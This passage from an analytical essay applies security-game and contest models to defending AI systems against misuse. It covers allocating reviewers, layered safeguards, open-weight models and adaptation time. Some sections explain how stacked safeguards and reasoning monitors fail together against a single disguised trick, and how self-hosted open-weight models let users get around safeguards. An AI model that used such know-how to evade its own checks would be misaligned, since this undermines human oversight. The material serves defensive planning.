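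The defender's own losses do not appear in the formula. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that even when the two sides value targets differently, the defender's equilibrium plan is the one that minimises the attacker's best expected payoff. The political scientist Robert Powell reached a similar result in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009), where the defender divides resources among sites before the attacker strikes. The defender again minimises the attacker's best payoff, even though the game is not zero-sum, and neither side randomises. If several sites tie as the attacker's best choice, it strikes the one that hurts the defender least.

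Letting the attacker see the defence first can reverse the advice from the Lotto game. Suppose again that the attacker values A at 4, B at 6 and C at 10, while the defender's losses are 10, 6 and 4. In the Lotto game the defender guarded A 92% of the time and C only 15%, but in the security game the best coverage is 3% for A, 35% for B and 61% for C. This makes the attacker indifferent between the three, and slightly less coverage on C is enough to make it attack there. The defender then loses 1.55 on average. Guarding C heavily works because the attacker makes only one attack, and the defender wants it to be on C, where it loses least, and to fail often.

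The plan is also fragile, because an attacker who in fact shares the defender's values will strike A, which is almost unguarded, and cause a loss of 9.7. The plan of 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03 limits the loss to 3.87 whatever the attacker wants. A company unsure of its opponents' motives could reasonably choose that plan instead.

### An attacker whose aims are unknown

In *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007), the attacker knows how much it values each target, but the defender has only a probability distribution over those values. Bier (2005), in a report of the same title, explains the model with two targets. Each extra dollar of defence lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, by less each time and never to zero. The attacker sees the spending and strikes the target with the highest product of value and chance of success. Because the defender can divide money finely,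 neither side needs to randomise.

In the example with three channels, uncertainty about the attacker's aims raises the defender's average loss. Suppose the attacker is equally likely to value the channels at 10, 6 and 4 or to want money and value them at 4, 6 and 10. The best plan for one team gives coverage of about 0.45, 0.09 and 0.45, with an average loss of 3.82. The safe plan of 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03 has an average loss only slightly higher, at 3.87. If the defender could find out which attacker it faced before placing the team, the average loss would fall to 2.71. Bier likewise stresses the value of intelligence about attackers' aims. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences* (Wang and Bier, 2012) describes a way to estimate those aims by asking experts to rank targets and inferring the weights that would produce the rankings.

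Bier and colleagues also found that a target can be too secure. If the company has no defences, the money-seeking attacker strikes C and the company loses 4. The company should refuse even a free offer to make C impregnable, because the attacker would move to B and the company would lose 6. This applies only to attackers who can change channel, which most fraud rings can't.

Bier applied the point to American security grants. Congress had guaranteed every state at least 0.75% of the money for terrorism preparedness, whatever its risk. A separate programme for the most threatened cities grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. Spreading money this way leaves less for more likely targets and may also push attackers towards them.

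Defence becomes less worthwhile as the number of targets grows. If a defender can't tell *N* targets apart, each has a 1 in *N* chance of attack, but protecting each one takes the same effort however many there are. Beyond some number, the best plan is to protect none of them, unless a few stand out from the rest.

Where they don't, Bier suggests making attacks more costly instead. An attacker who must give up money, safety or a better use of time will strike only if the expected gain exceeds that loss. Suppose the defender faces the earlier attacker, with values 10, 6 and 4, and a full-time team costs the defender 4 units. If attacking is free, the defender should buy 0.4 of a team, because any more would cost more than it saved. If attacking costs 4, the defender should buy 0.93 of a team, just enough to make every attack unprofitable. If attacking costs 7, 0.3 of a team is enough to do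 so. The best level of defence therefore rises and then falls as attacks become more costly, as Bier describes for the general model. Identity checks and account bans raise the cost of AI misuse.

The model leaves out how hard the attacker tries. A third paper called *Choosing what to protect* (Hausken, 2014) lets the chance of success depend on the effort of both sides, as in the Blotto family.

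### Hazards that do not react

In 2007, Powell also studied how to divide a budget between protecting against terrorism and natural disasters. Unlike terrorists, floods do not react to defences, so spending on the two risks brings different returns.

The example can be extended with a fourth hazard, accidents by well-meaning users, which cause an average loss of 5 units and which one full-time team would prevent entirely. Effort spent on accidents always saves 5 units per team. Against the attacker, the first 0.4 of a team saves 10 units per team, and after that the return falls to 3.75 because A and B must both be covered. With one team, the defender should put 0.4 into A and 0.6 into accidents. The total expected loss is then 8, compared with 8.87 if the whole team faces the attacker. A planner who ranked the hazards by size would miss this split, because the remaining threat of 6 from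 the attacker is larger than the 5 from accidents.

### When it matters that the attacker can see

A company may not know how much of its plan attackers can see. In a zero-sum game this makes no difference, by von Neumann's theorem. Korzhyk and colleagues extended part of that result to games that are not zero-sum. They showed that if the attacker makes only one attack, and a team able to guard a group of targets can also guard any part of the group, then the best plan to commit to publicly is also an equilibrium plan when both sides move at once. The defender can therefore use that plan without knowing whether anyone is watching.

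The defender can still lose less when the attacker sees the plan, because it can then steer the attack. Against the money-seeking attacker, the defender loses 1.55 if the attacker sees the plan and 3.87 on average if it can't. The equilibrium plan is the same in both cases, but the attacker who can't see it strikes A 19% of the time, B 32% and C 48%.

Air marshals don't meet the condition about groups of targets, because a marshal who flies out has to fly back and so can't guard only one of the two flights. In one example from Korzhyk and colleagues, a single team must guard targets 1 and 2 together or neither, and the defender would much rather face an attack on target 1. If the attacker is watching, the team guards both targets only half the time, because constant protection would send the attacker to target 2. Otherwise it guards them all the time. Cases where the best defence depends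 on whether the attacker is watching were extremely rare in the games that Korzhyk and colleagues generated by computer.

The two plans differed much more often when the attacker could make several attacks at once. In one example, a guard can protect one of three targets, and the attacker makes two attacks. If the first target is attacked, the defender loses 10 with the guard there and 11 without, so guarding it barely reduces the damage. An attack on either of the other two causes a loss of 3 if that target is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. If the attacker can see the plan, the guard spends two-thirds of the time at the first target, which is enough to send both attacks elsewhere, and the expected loss is 5. If the attacker can't see the plan, guarding the first target deters nobody, so the guard divides the time between the other two. The attacker then always attacks the first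 target and one of the others, and the expected loss is 12.5.

The three-channel example is less fragile, since two simultaneous attacks double the loss to 7.74 but leave the best plan unchanged. With three attacks, every channel gets hit whatever the team does, so it should guard A every day. A company whose attackers each stay in their own channel is close to that position. Security games are more useful against a state service that can choose among channels.

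### What to publish and what to hide

Bier argues that a defender who moves first can't end up worse off by publishing its plan, because it can always announce the plan it would have used in secret, and announcing a different plan may do better. Publishing can divert an attacker to a less harmful target or deter it altogether. But a defender who has allocated its money badly would rather keep its plan secret.

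The argument depends on the model's assumptions, and Bier lists several reasons for secrecy. Some resources can't be divided, such as air marshals, so if there are too few for every flight, the service has to hide which flights have one. Attackers may not know which targets are valuable, and defenders of computer networks exploit this with *honeypots*, decoy machines that appear to hold something worth stealing. Attackers may also treat protection as a sign of value or, like some hackers, prefer well-defended targets for the prestige.

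Powell (2007) studied a related dilemma in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*. A defender who knows that a site is weak wants to spend more on it, but the spending may reveal the weakness to an attacker.

An AI company can gain by announcing that it screens every biology request, because the announcement may deter misuse, but it should keep secret which accounts its analysts will audit this week. Each refusal also gives an attacker information. If a classifier blocks one laboratory method and lets similar ones through, the attacker learns which method matters.

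### Airports, flights and ports

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have scheduled patrols with a security game since August 2007. The program, ARMOR, uses weighted random selection to decide when and where to set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals the dog teams patrol. By January 2009, officers at its checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles. The US Federal Air Marshal Service began limited use of a similar program, IRIS, in October 2009.

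Jain and colleagues report that police found more offences at checkpoints after ARMOR was deployed, including 30 drug-related offences in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before deployment. This is weak evidence for the game theory because a larger budget also let the police staff several checkpoints a day instead of one, as Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) explain in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*. The people caught were also mostly not the terrorists the system was meant to stop.

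Nobody can count the attacks that never happen, which are the ones that matter most. Taylor and colleagues considered switching the system on and off to compare results, but judged this impractical at best and unethical at worst. The evaluators relied instead on simulations, laboratory games and expert opinion.

The simulations compared ARMOR's game-theoretic schedules with uniform schedules, which gave every terminal the same chance of a patrol. Across four versions of the airport game, six dog teams on the uniform schedule earned the defender an average payoff of −1.47. Three teams on the game-theoretic schedule earned 1.11, and six earned 4.41. For air marshals, in a test on a week of real flights with made-up payoffs, the uniform schedule was 19% behind the game-theoretic one in the largest region, which had 2,571 flights. The attackers in these simulations behave exactly as the model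 assumes, so the results show how much the schedules gain if the model is right.

Researchers tested that assumption in laboratory games. Volunteers played attackers trying to take gold guarded by pirates, and were paid according to how well they did. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniform ones in every condition, whether the players saw the defender's probabilities perfectly or not at all. The volunteers were not terrorists, so real attackers may behave differently.

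Jain and colleagues also examined the old schedules, in which the police moved the checkpoint in a cycle with some random changes but never put it in the same place two days running. A simulated attacker with simple pattern recognition learned to exploit that. People are bad at producing random sequences, so a program that randomises the schedule may be useful even if the payoffs it uses are rough estimates. When the researchers multiplied the defender's losses from successful attacks by four, ARMOR's strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. Little change is expected, because the formula for coverage contains only the attacker's payoffs.

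The officers disliked an early version of ARMOR that dictated the dog patrols in great detail, and responded better to schedules that left them some freedom. After that, they chose not to override ARMOR's schedules, though they could have. The air marshals evaluated IRIS themselves and decided to start using it, but disclosed no details.

The US Coast Guard also plans patrols with a security game that allows for attackers who sometimes choose badly. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, credit security games with saving the US government more than $100 million, citing two studies from 2020, one of them on the Coast Guard. This estimate does not measure how many attacks the patrols prevented.

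### Assigning AI reviewers

In a position paper without experiments, Kim and colleagues, including Tambe, propose using security games for AI oversight. They suggest three uses: checking training data for examples planted to corrupt a model, assigning reviewers to test a model before and after release, and deciding which of several models should handle each task.

The proposal for reviewers is the closest to the problem of misuse channels. An organisation has a limited number of reviewers, some human experts and some weaker language models, and has to divide them among domains such as coding, medicine and law. Coding errors may be common but mostly do little harm, while medical errors may be rarer but much more harmful. The organisation estimates the payoffs for each domain and solves the game to find how much coverage each should get. The reviewers then red-team the model in the domains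 they have drawn. In the three-channel example, a red team would spend most of its month on A, about a third on B and a single day on C.

Kim and colleagues concede that attackers can't fully observe how an organisation audits its models. They defend the assumption as conservative, because a plan that works when its details partly leak should also work when they don't. The theorem of Korzhyk and colleagues supports this claim for a single attack, but the claim can fail with several attacks at once, as it does with the sensitive target.

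A more serious difficulty is their suggestion that the attacker can also represent uncertainty about where a model will fail by accident. Accidents do not move to the domain with the fewest reviewers. If accidents were equally likely in A, B and C, one team should guard A all the time, for an average loss of 3.33, compared with 3.87 under the security-game plan. Treating chance as an opponent is cautious, but it increases the average loss when the hazard doesn't react to the defence.

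Kim and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles. The payoffs should reflect rare disasters, which an average error rate hides. The plan is sensitive to the losses assigned to them. If a breach in A caused a loss of 100 instead of 10, the best coverage of A would rise from 0.61 to 0.94 and C would get nothing. There is also little data for estimating real attackers' aims, and both models and attackers change over time.

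Another obstacle is that different kinds of reviewer, such as a doctor, a weaker language model and an automated test, make different mistakes. No common framework converts their checks into a single unit of coverage. Ten automated tests may stop no more attacks than one if they all miss the same attacks.

Tasks also cross the boundaries between domains. An AI agent that reads patient records and writes software to analyse them works in both medicine and coding, and a flaw in its code could harm patients even if medical reviewers had checked everything in their own domain. This violates the efficient algorithms' assumption that the loss depends only on which target the attacker strikes and whether the defender is covering it.

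## Weakest links, several defenders and open-weight models

The models so far have mostly added up harm channel by channel, but many defences don't work that way. If an AI model explains a dangerous laboratory method through its coding tool, a refusal in the chat app doesn't help, because the user already has the method. Other attacks need several steps to succeed, so blocking any one step stops the whole attack. With the budgets used in the example, these differences change the effort needed for a good defence by a factor of nine.

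### Sums, weakest links and chains

Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) uses a walled city to illustrate three cases. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, the city's safety depends on *total effort*. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb over the lowest point, safety depends on the *weakest link*. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the *best shot*.

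Varian asked how the efforts of several people combine, but the same distinctions apply to one defender with several channels. Fraud is close to a sum, since each successful scam adds its own loss. The laboratory method is a weakest-link problem. An attacker who wants to release a pathogen faces a chain of steps, from getting instructions and obtaining materials to making the agent and spreading it, and failure at any step ends the attempt. Real defences mix these three cases. A single model may have a chain of safeguards, while an attacker who can choose among several models needs only one of them to fail.

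### When one breach is enough

Paarporn and Marden give the solution for a Lotto game in which the defender has to hold all *n* channels and the attacker needs only one. In equilibrium, the chance that no channel falls is

$$\Pr(\text{no breach})=\begin{cases}\dfrac{X}{2nY} & \text{if } X<nY\\[2ex] 1-\dfrac{nY}{2X} & \text{if } X\ge nY\end{cases}$$

This is the ordinary Lotto formula with *nY* in place of *Y*, so the defender does as well as it would in the ordinary game against an attacker with *n* times the budget. If the defender has 60 units, the attacker has 100 and there are three channels, the chance of no breach is 60/600, or 10%. To reach 90%, the defender needs 1,500 units, compared with 500 if it had only one channel to protect. The harm values of A, B and C don't matter here, because a breach of any channel is a total loss.

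The number of channels matters here, unlike in the ordinary Lotto game, where splitting fraud into two channels of the same total value doesn't hurt the defender. Adding a fourth channel lowers the chance of no breach from 10% to 7.5%. The relevant number is how many separate ways in the attacker has, however the organisation labels them.

The defender draws one random amount and puts that much on each of the three channels, because an uneven defence would send the attacker to the weakest one. With these budgets, the amount is zero 80% of the time and otherwise anything up to 200 units per channel. The attacker picks one channel at random and puts everything there. Spreading the attack wouldn't help, because only the largest attack counts against equal defences.

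The 10% depends on the defender saving up its budget. On the days it defends, it uses 300 units on average, five times its daily budget of 60. If it could never use more than 60, the attacker could put 100 on any one channel and win every time. A defender with 300 units a day would never lose, as in the Blotto game with hard budgets. Hard limits therefore make the result more extreme in both directions. In practice, analysts can't store their hours, while attackers can stockpile accounts and software flaws. A defender who can't save up can do no better than the formula allows and will often do worse.

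The theorem assumes that both sides have fixed budgets with no other use. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, survey a version in which effort costs money and either side can stay out. Suppose a breach costs the defender 20 and is worth 4 to the attacker. If the larger effort always wins, the attacker does not attack 40% of the time and otherwise strikes one channel at random. The defender puts the same random amount on all three channels, averaging 2 units each, and a breach happens 30% of the time. Kovenock and Roberson proved that an attacker in this position strikes at most one target in every equilibrium.

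If luck plays a part, so that each side's chance of winning a channel equals its share of the effort there, the attacker instead makes a small attack on every channel and neither side randomises. The survey credits this result to Clark and Konrad. With the same stakes, the attacker puts 0.39 units on each channel, the defender puts 1.93 on each, and the chance of a breach is 42%. Attempts to get past AI safeguards involve a good deal of luck, so this version is probably closer to what a company sees. The advice for the defender hardly changes, since it spreads about 6 units evenly in both cases. But an analyst reading the logs should not take light probing on every channel as a sign that there is no serious attack.

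### Chains of barriers

A chain reverses the advantage, because an attempt has to get past every barrier. Suppose there are three barriers and each would stop half of all attempts on its own. If they fail independently, 12.5% of attempts get through (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2). If they all fail on the same attempts, the second and third barriers add nothing and 50% get through.

Layered safeguards are a chain of this kind. A company may train a model to refuse, screen the request before the model sees it, screen the reply before the user does, and run a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. The layers are unlikely to be independent, because the same company builds them, often from similar examples of misuse, and a request disguised as a chemistry student's homework may get past them all. Suppose each of three barriers still stops half of all attempts, but one attempt in five uses a trick that beats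 every barrier of that type. Then 24% get through, and adding more such barriers can't bring the figure below 20%. A fourth barrier of the same type would lower it from 24% to 22%. A fourth barrier that stops only 30% of attempts, whether or not they use the trick, would lower it to 17%.

Cheng's *Redundancy and Reliability* (2005) showed that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable, because staff who know that a colleague is also checking have less reason to check carefully. Reviewers of flagged conversations may also be less careful if they expect a classifier to catch whatever they miss.

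Paarporn and Marden's formula also covers a chain of barriers if the attacker and defender swap roles in the formula, since the attacker must now win at every barrier. With three barriers, 60 units for the defender and 100 for the attacker, the attacker succeeds 28% of the time.

| How breaches combine | Result with 60 units against 100 | Defender's budget for a 90% result |
|---|---|---|
| Harms add up | Keeps 30% of the value | 500 |
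| One breach in three channels is enough | 10% chance of no breach | 1,500 |
| The attacker must pass three barriers | 72% chance of stopping the attack | 167 |

In the chain game, the defender puts all its movable effort on one barrier at random, and the attacker has to bring enough effort for all three because it can't tell which one is strong. An attacker facing software barriers can test them, see where a request fails and concentrate there, so the 72% is too favorable to the defender.

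Repeated attempts also make a chain more likely to fail. If each attempt independently has a 12.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 74%. A company that bans an account after two or three suspicious requests can keep this probability much lower, as long as opening a new account takes the attacker some money or effort.

### Several companies, one attacker

If one model refuses a user, the user can try another. Suppose a careful company has three independent barriers that each stop half of attempts, a careless company has only one such barrier, and their models are equally capable. An attacker who tries each model once succeeds 56% of the time. Adding a fourth barrier at the careful company lowers this to 53%, while adding a second at the careless company lowers it to 34%. The careful company is the one willing to pay for another barrier, even though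 the barrier would help far more at the careless company.

Varian's paper explains why companies left to themselves don't correct this. Each company adds effort only until the last unit costs as much as it saves that company. Suppose a unit of effort costs 1, a failure costs one company 10 and the other 4, and the chance of avoiding failure is 1 − *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>, where *x* is the effort that counts. Acting alone, the company with more to lose would stop at 90% reliability and the other at 75%.

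| What counts | Reliability the companies choose | Reliability that is best for the two together |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 90% | 93% |
| Weakest link | 75% | 86% |

Under total effort, the company with more to lose makes all the effort and the other *free rides*, meaning it benefits from the protection without contributing. In the weakest-link case neither company can free ride, but the one with less to lose sets the level for both, so the other gains nothing by going beyond 75%. Lower levels are equilibria too, since neither company gains by being more careful than its partner. Varian found that the companies reach the best of these equilibria when one moves first and the other can see what it did, which is one reason for companies to publish what they do.

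He also found that two identical companies would choose the best level of effort in the weakest-link case without outside pressure. But when companies have different costs, adding more of them tends to make a system more reliable if reliability depends on total effort. It tends to make the system less reliable if reliability depends on the weakest link, because a larger group is more likely to include a company for which care is very expensive.

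Computer security has other cases in which one organisation's carelessness harms its neighbours. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) begins with an airline that checks all its own passengers' bags but can still lose a plane to a bag that another airline checked badly and passed on. In the AI case, a hacker could use a poorly guarded model to break into a company that guards its own model well. Suppose protection costs 2, a breach costs 10, and an unprotected company has a 25% chance of a breach through its own systems. If the other company is protected, paying 2 saves 2.5 on average, so it's worthwhile. If the other company is unprotected and has a 40% chance of passing on a breach, paying 2 saves only 1.5, because the company may suffer a breach anyway. So if each company expects the other to stay unprotected, neither pays. Each then loses 5.5 on average, although both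 could have been safe for 2 each.

Kunreuther and Heal found these two outcomes, everyone investing or nobody, over a wide range of costs and risks when the companies are identical. In some situations, the incentive to invest shrinks towards zero as the number of unprotected companies grows. Their follow-up, which has the same main title, *Interdependent Security*, gives conditions under which a bad equilibrium can tip into a good one and identifies the smallest group whose investment would lead everyone else to invest. In the two-company example, one company is enough, because once either commits to protection, the other is better off investing too.

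These models treat the danger as a fixed risk, like an accident. Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz (2012), in *Interdependent Defense Games*, replaced it with an attacker who chooses where to strike, and tested a method for finding approximate equilibria on a network of about 27,000 nodes modelled on the Internet. A deliberate attacker adds an opposite effect, because one defender's precautions may divert the attacker to somebody else. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) examines both effects together. When the defenders' systems are only weakly connected, the diversion effect dominates, and defenders tend to over-invest more as the defence is divided among more decision-makers, because each tries to be a less attractive target than the others. When the systems depend heavily on each other, dividing the defence among a moderate number of decision-makers causes serious under-investment, although dividing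 it among very many can come close to the best result.

AI companies could put too much or too little effort into preventing a given kind of misuse. A company that wants only to avoid headlines about its own model has some reason to outdo its rivals on the misuse that journalists test for. The public gains less from this than the company does, because it suffers the same harm whichever model the attacker ends up using.

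Paarporn and Marden describe a case in which one defender benefits by helping another. Two defenders with separate sets of channels face one attacker, who divides its budget between them. Suppose each set is worth 10, the strong defender has 90 units, the weak one has 10, and the attacker has 100. The attacker does best to spend 70 against the strong defender and 30 against the weak one, and the defenders keep 61% and 17% of their value. If the strong defender openly gives 10 units to the weak one, the attacker does best to move 10 units there as well. Because this draws the attacker away from the strong defender, both defenders gain, with the strong one keeping 62.5% and the weak one 25%. The strong defender would be worse off if it threw the 10 units away, and Paarporn and Marden report that discarding units always hurts the defender who does it. Transfers don't help the giver at all budgets,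 but the result gives defenders a selfish reason to share safeguards, at least when the attacker has a fixed budget and wants to attack both.

### Shared minimum standards

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that the cost of defeating safeguards differs more than a hundredfold between leading AI models. FAR.AI argues that the security of the whole group therefore depends heavily on the weakest models an attacker can reach, and it has published a minimum standard for every leading model. The standard lists attacks that a model should withstand with only the defences that other developers already use. Governments could require it when they buy AI, or use it to decide which models to test more closely. FAR.AI doesn't treat meeting the standard as proof that a model is safe.

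Varian's analysis supports a standard of this kind. Where total effort counts, a court can get the right amount of care by making the company that can prevent failures most cheaply pay for the others' losses. That doesn't work for a weakest link, because the defence needs both companies to be careful, and a company that is always compensated has no reason to be. Varian's solution is a rule of *due care*, under which a company pays for the resulting losses only if its effort falls below a set level. In the invented case above, that level would be the effort that gives 86% reliability. Companies can also use the rule to choose which of the many possible equilibria to aim for.

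In Varian's model, every company suffers when the system fails, but AI companies bear little of the loss from fraud, so a standard based only on their own losses would be too low. Somebody also has to enforce the standard. The companies with the weakest safeguards have to spend the most to comply, and a company outside the government's reach may not comply at all.

### A route that monitoring cannot reach

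An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can study how it works. But once the weights are public, the maker can't monitor the model's use, ban an account, improve the safeguards on copies already in use or withdraw those copies. The maker can train the model to refuse some requests before release, but users can often undo that training cheaply. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

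In the security game, an open model puts a floor under the attacker's payoff. Suppose a breach in channel A is worth 10 with the best closed model and 6 with the best open one. The defender has one team, which can guard only the closed model. It should cover A 40% of the time, which lowers the expected value of an attack through the closed model to 6. More coverage doesn't help, because the attacker would use the open model instead. Guarding B and C doesn't lower the attacker's best payoff either, because they are worth no more than 6 even when unguarded. The expected loss is 6, up from 3.87 without the open model, and 60% of the team's time has no effect on it. If the open model improves until an attack with it is worth 8, only 20% of the team's time is useful.

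The benefit of a closed model's safeguards therefore depends on how much more an attacker could do with that model than with the best open one. The team's remaining time is better spent reducing the harm that an attack with an open model can do, for instance by helping likely victims fix their software.

The gap between open and closed models is easiest to measure in hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that recent open models match closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On short tasks that test particular hacking skills, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a longer simulated attack, it got as far as a closed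 model almost seven months older. A full attempt at the longer attack cost roughly $85 with the older closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model.

The estimate covers only hacking, and AISI thinks it slightly understates what open models can do, since the testers didn't try to get the best performance out of them. The figures also don't show how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

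Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, was a further advance for open models. In the same 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. An attacker with a private copy can run it as often as the budget allows, and at that rate ten more independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be a harder target. Kimi K3 also never managed to turn a known flaw in Chrome's software into full control of the program, which the best models did in about half of the 41 cases.

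A second tester, Irregular, found a similar delay. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of long hacking scenarios that no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models solved some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has now solved some too.

### Leaving hacking out of the training

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can still choose what the model learns. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, so that the open release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

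| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The score had risen by 57 points in the 14 weeks between Kimi K3 and the uncut version, and the cuts lowered it by only 9.5 points. If progress was steady over those weeks, the cuts set attackers back by two to four weeks, depending on how the scores are scaled.

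Even that overstates the benefit to the public, because attackers can download DeepSeek's model instead. Without the cuts, the best open model in the table would have solved 90.5% of the tasks. With them, the best one solves 85.7%, so the cuts reduced what attackers can get by about 5 points, not 9.5. Moonshot bore the full burden of the restriction, but about half of the benefit was lost because DeepSeek did not match it.

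Such cuts can also hurt legitimate users. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls this the use-misuse trade-off: a model that knows less virology is less useful to a bioterrorist, but also to students and disease researchers. Security teams also need to know how attacks work.

### The adaptation buffer

If a dangerous capability will spread sooner or later, defenders can use the time before it does to prepare. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an *adaptation buffer*. It starts when people can clearly see that a capability is coming and ends when the capability becomes widely available.

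Toner was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models out of the hands of criminals and terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and adding technical safeguards. She objects that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly after someone first reaches it, even though the cost of training the very best model keeps rising. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government could restrict the best current models by watching a few large data centres. But to stop people from ever reaching a fixed level, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid, it would have to watch more and more people with ever smaller computers. She compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until anyone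 with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion.

Toner would use the buffer to strengthen the likely targets. For hacking, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building defensive software with the best available models, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biology, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, working on vaccines that protect against many viruses, and detecting outbreaks earlier. She offers these as sketches, since she isn't an expert in either field.

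She sees two ways to make the buffer longer. Developers can delay the open release of new capabilities, as most already do by keeping their best models private. Researchers can forecast capabilities earlier, for instance by testing how much a model helps novices with laboratory work. Forecasting a capability three months earlier gives defenders as much extra time as delaying its release by three months, without users having to give anything up.

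### What a lead of a few months is worth

The value of a lead depends on how long defenders need to prepare. Suppose they start on the day a closed model first shows a capability, and attackers get the same capability from an open model several months later. The table shows how many months attackers have the capability before the defence is ready.

| Months needed to prepare | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 10 months |
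|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 24 | 20 | 17 | 14 |

An extra month of lead shortens exposure by a month if the defence would otherwise be late, but makes no difference if it would be ready anyway. By AISI's estimates, the lead in hacking has shrunk by two to three months since 2025. That does not affect a software company that can find and fix its worst flaws within three months, but an electricity supplier that needs a year to replace its control systems has lost two or three months of protection. If the supplier makes steady progress over that year, a four-month lead lets it finish a third of the work before attackers arrive.

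The lead is also shorter for defenders who start late. A company that notices the new capability three months after it first appears has one month left out of four. If the new model's maker restricts access, defenders may not be able to use it during the lead, and then they can prepare only in general terms. Some delays help defenders, since criminals need time to adopt a new model and build tools around it.

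Preparation times differ far more between channels than the lead does. Software makers can often repair a flaw in days or weeks, though customers may take months to install the repair. A new vaccine or a national system for screening DNA orders can take years, longer than any plausible delay in releasing open models. The slowest defences therefore need money before the capability appears, even if the fast-moving channels produce most of the current attacks. If channel A in the example needed 24 months of preparation and C needed three, a planner could leave C until the first closed model showed the capability, but would need to start on A about a year and a half before that.

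Toner doesn't promise that this will work. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, the buffers may be too short for any of them. A new technique could also suddenly make already public models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. For help with known pathogens, she judged that the buffer had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had found in its own tests that its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help.

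## Returns on effort, and the split between red-teaming, safeguards and monitoring

A planner who knows when to start defending a channel still has to decide how much effort to put there, and that depends on how much protection each extra unit adds. In the Blotto game, an extra unit either changes who wins the channel or has no effect. Returns on most protective work are more gradual. A second analyst looking for romance scams will usually find fewer new accounts than the first, but will still find some.

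### From winning outright to better odds

A *contest success function* turns the effort of both sides into the defender's chance of holding a channel, or its share of what is at stake there. Paarporn and Marden write it as *W*(*x*, *y*), and the defender's payoff is then the sum of *v<sub>c</sub>W*(*x<sub>c</sub>*, *y<sub>c</sub>*) over all channels. Under the winner-take-all rule, *W* jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the defender matches the attacker. The best-known gradual family carries the name of the economist Gordon Tullock:

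$$W(x,y)=\frac{x^k}{x^k+y^k}$$

The exponent *k* sets how much an advantage counts. Suppose the defender has 60 units in a channel and the attacker has 100.

| Rule | Defender's chance of holding the channel |
|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 37.5% |
| *k* = 2 | 26.5% |
| *k* = 5 | 7.2% |
| Larger amount wins | 0% |

With *k* = 1, neither side needs to randomise. In the Blotto game, a defender who always put 30 units into A, 18 into B and 12 into C lost everything to an attacker who knew it. Under the gradual rule, the same split is the defender's best plan even if the attacker sees it. The attacker's best response is 50, 30 and 20, which leaves the defender with 7.5 of the 20 units of value (37.5%), compared with 6 in the Lotto game. A company whose extra effort improves the odds a little at a time therefore has less need to keep its allocation secret.

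### Equal marginal returns

In that equilibrium, one more unit of defence would save about 0.08 units of value whether it went to A, B or C. If the last unit in A saved more than the last unit in C, the defender could gain by moving effort from C to A until the two returns matched. A channel should get nothing if even its first unit would save less than the last unit spent elsewhere. Economists call this the principle of equal marginal returns.

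It is easiest to apply to a threat that does not react to the defence. Suppose each channel's expected loss is its value divided by 1 plus the effort spent there, so that the first unit halves the loss in an undefended channel. The defender has 10 units. An extra unit in channel *i* then saves about

$$\frac{v_i}{(1+x_i)^2}$$

and this is the same everywhere when 1 + *x<sub>i</sub>* is proportional to the square root of *v<sub>i</sub>*. The square roots of 10, 6 and 4 are 3.16, 2.45 and 2, which gives the allocation in the first row.

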